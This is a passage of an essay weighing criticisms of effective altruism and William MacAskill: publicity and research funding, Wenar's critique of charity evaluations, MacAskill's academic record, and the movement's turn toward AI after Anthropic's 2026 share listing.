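*What We Owe the Future* received unusually wide publicity for a philosophy book when it came out in August 2022. Crary lists a *New Yorker* profile, the cover of *TIME*, an appearance on *The Daily Show* and an endorsement from Elon Musk. Torres and Read add coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Foreign Affairs* and the BBC.

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, claims that wealthy backers gave MacAskill a budget of up to $10 million to promote the book. Torres is a hostile critic and relies on a single unnamed whistleblower at one of the publicity firms, who also said that MacAskill was paying one firm $12,000 a month. At that rate, the firm would receive $144,000 a year, under 2 per cent of $10 million, though MacAskill used several firms. The $10 million was also an upper limit, so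 actual spending may have been lower. Even so, a publicity budget near that size would suit a political campaign more than a work of philosophy.

The movement also funded a political campaign that year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), a political action committee that Sam Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Oregon. Flynn had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had voted in two of the previous 30 elections.

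Much of the research money came from the same few people. Open Philanthropy supported both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, and FTX's Future Fund also gave to the Global Priorities Institute. Greaves and MacAskill therefore wrote their case for spending more on the long term at an institute that depended partly on donors who already agreed with it.

Selective funding can distort a field even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose a donor funds ten philosophers to study whether his cause matters, and four conclude that it does. He renews the grants of all four, but only two of the other six. Supporters now make up two-thirds of the funded researchers, up from 40 per cent.

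In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) worries that the economic interests of billionaires, and of PhDs who need research jobs, seem to have captured the movement intellectually. Chappell defends billionaire philanthropy on the ground that, while billionaires exist, we should want them to spend their money well. That is sensible, but it doesn't address whether reliance on a few rich funders distorts the movement, which he says in a footnote is beyond the scope of his paper.

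Chappell points out that critics have interests too. Several contributors to Crary's collection complain that their own projects lost out when funders began to compare results. He adds that comfortable academics have reasons to prefer a morality that requires them to say the right things over one that requires them to give money. That is fair, and readers have reason to be wary of both sides.

### Wenar and the art of misleading with the truth

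Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in *Wired* in March 2024, shortly before Bankman-Fried's sentencing. He attacked the movement's record on global health, the strongest part of its case, rather than its arguments about the far future. Wenar had once asked a table of young aid workers which charity saves the most lives. One answered, "None of them," and the group went on to describe corrupt officials, clueless bosses and nights spent hoping they were doing more good than harm.

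The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reduced Wenar's case to two points: the charities that effective altruists recommend have bad effects as well as good ones, and nobody can be sure which effects they will have. He replied that neither point is a reason to stop giving, and that rich people who help only those near them will abandon the people in greatest need, most of whom live far away.

Schliesser accepts most of this but thinks Pettigrew missed an important part of the argument. On Wenar's account, distant aid predictably benefits people with careers in aid organisations, while outside money distorts incentives and power in the places it reaches. Schliesser adds that South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a generation, and that foreign charity was not a main cause.

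Wenar's alternative is less clear. He describes a friend, the philosopher Aaron James, who got to know people on an Indonesian island and tried to shift power to them. Pettigrew and Schliesser both dismiss this as hopelessly individual. A reader named Matt objected that Wenar meant it as an example of a political approach, in which outsiders support people building their own institutions.

Wenar's best-known political proposal is to stop buying oil and other resources from dictators, a reform that MacAskill had dismissed as very unlikely to succeed. Chris Armstrong, who has written a paper criticising the proposal, commented that Wenar ignores the evidence on how economic sanctions hurt the poor. If Armstrong is right, Wenar has ignored evidence that his own reform could do harm, which is what he accuses effective altruists of doing.

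Chappell thinks Wenar's article misleads its readers even where it is accurate. In *Moral Misdirection* (2024), he gives the example of Don, who shares news of every violent crime that immigrants commit and ignores the rest. Every story is true, but Don's audience ends up with a false picture. Chappell says in *A trilogy on anti-philanthropic misdirection* (2024) that public writers should make their audience's beliefs more accurate overall, with the most weight on the beliefs that matter most.

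By that standard, a list of harms isn't enough. At $5,000 a life, $1 million spent on bed nets saves 200 people. To show that the money did no net good, a critic would need to identify side effects as bad as 200 deaths. Wenar's examples may show that charities should report harms more prominently, but the harms he describes fall far short of that total.

MacAskill fails the same standard, however. He praised deworming in *Doing Good Better* without mentioning the test scores, and praised Bankman-Fried's Corolla without mentioning the luxury complex. What he said was true in both cases, but his audience would have wanted to know what he left out. These omissions are better evidence of advocacy than anything in Torres and Read's comparison of the two longtermisms.

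### The academic record

MacAskill has a strong publication record by the ordinary standards of philosophy. "The Infectiousness of Nihilism", published in *Ethics* in 2013, discusses a threat to the kind of theory of moral uncertainty he favours, namely that even a slight belief that nothing matters might upset every comparison between options. In 2016 *Mind* published his proposal to treat moral theories as voters, and the *Journal of Philosophy* has published his work on decision theory and on comparing the scales of different moral theories. Referees at these journals reject most of what they receive and have no stake in effective altruism.

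But those papers are about uncertainty, not longtermism. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" circulated as a working paper for six years before appearing in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves co-edited. An anonymous referee pressed Greaves and MacAskill on at least one serious objection, so the paper did get critical outside review. Still, acceptance into a book that one of the authors co-edited is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by *Mind*.

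The same book is good evidence that the field takes criticism seriously. David Thorstad, who edited it with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, has done more than almost anyone to show where longtermists' calculations go wrong, and the contributors come from both sides of the debate and from fields as different as law and mathematics. Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and Andreas Mogensen all worked at the Global Priorities Institute, so its donors funded some of the best objections to their own priorities, which a mere lobby group would be unlikely to do.

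Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge the weak points in their case for strong longtermism, and MacAskill has been just as open about the strongest objections to his later work.

He has also changed his mind, sometimes against the views of people around him. He argued against the hinge of history hypothesis when he thought many longtermists took it seriously. He and Greaves narrowed the main thesis, and he later shifted his focus from preventing extinction to improving the future.

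MacAskill's changes of mind are real, but they mostly moved him from one of the movement's causes to another. Even when he argued for saving money instead of spending it, he counted recruiting more altruists as a form of saving. It is hard to find a case where he concluded that the movement should have less money or fewer members. That doesn't show bad faith, since few economists conclude that their profession should shrink, but it does make his changes of mind weak evidence about whether the movement is worth having.

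### Does campaigning discredit an argument?

Peter Singer has campaigned for the poor and for animals for half a century. He wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" to get people to give, and philosophers still teach it as philosophy. When John Arthur found a weakness in it, Singer conceded the point. In July 2024 Singer debated Crary on the American programme Open to Debate about whether the effective altruism movement takes the right approach to giving.

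Readers don't have to trust Singer to judge his drowning child example, because everything they need to judge it is in the example itself. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes first hearing it in a talk by a prominent effective altruist. He disliked it and afterwards harshly criticized effective altruism with his friends. Later the story began to bother him, and he felt its force even though he resented the speaker.

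Readers can judge some of MacAskill's arguments, such as those about the broken bottle on the trail or the couple and the child with migraines, without knowing who paid for the book. But the case for AI safety depends on a guess about how much of the risk $1 billion would remove. Readers can't check that guess, so they have to rely on the authors' judgement, and it matters that the authors' colleagues and funders stand to gain from a high number. The guess may be right, but it calls for a second estimate, just as a careful government would get one for a new railway if the first came from an economist working for the company that wants to build it.

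MacAskill's advocacy gives readers a reason to discount his guesses and to check what his popular books leave out, but not to reject a valid argument. Crary and Torres often go from discounting his guesses to rejecting valid arguments. Chappell, who thinks the movement's core principles are close to truisms, tends to treat the whole subject as if it consisted only of arguments.

### After Oxford

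The academic side of the project has shrunk. The Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute have both closed, and MacAskill now publishes mainly through Forethought, which posts essays on its own website. Readers point out serious problems in the comments, and he answers many of them. But nobody outside Forethought can block an essay or require changes before it appears, as a journal's referees can.

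In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wants the movement to help society through the transition to advanced AI. Beyond AI safety, that would mean working on the welfare and character of AI systems, AI persuasion, concentration of power, the protection of democracy, and the governance of space. He rejects both the idea that effective altruism's time has passed and a retreat to its older causes, such as global health and animal welfare. He also wants members to speak honestly and bravely instead of having a "PR mentality".

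That advice is welcome, though it implies that some people in the movement had been worrying too much about appearances. He and his colleagues at Forethought study several of the causes he recommends. He may well study them because he thinks they matter most, but he is still asking a movement he helped to found to adopt his own research agenda, which makes it hard to separate his philosophy from his advocacy.

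Much more money has since come to be at stake. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in autumn 2026, and several of its leaders have ties to effective altruism. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, cites an estimate that up to $156 billion could go to philanthropy as a result. That is about 150 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year, though nobody knows how much of that money effective altruists will direct. In October *The Economist* put the movement on its cover, called it the most important idea of the century and gave MacAskill space to reply.

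Torres, writing shortly before the listing, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic basically a part of it, and thinks the new money should worry everyone. Torres mostly accuses the movement of hypocrisy, for example over a mansion near Oxford that its umbrella organisation bought for $18.5 million. The accusation is a reason to watch how the movement spends its money, but it has no bearing on whether future people count morally.

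Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, from the same week in September, is more careful about the difference. Its author thinks effective altruism at its simplest is "good advice and almost impossible to disagree with", but considers the popular versions of longtermism and related ideas largely absurd. He is troubled that so many of the people warning about AI hold these ideas, but adds that their absurdity wouldn't mean that AI is safe.
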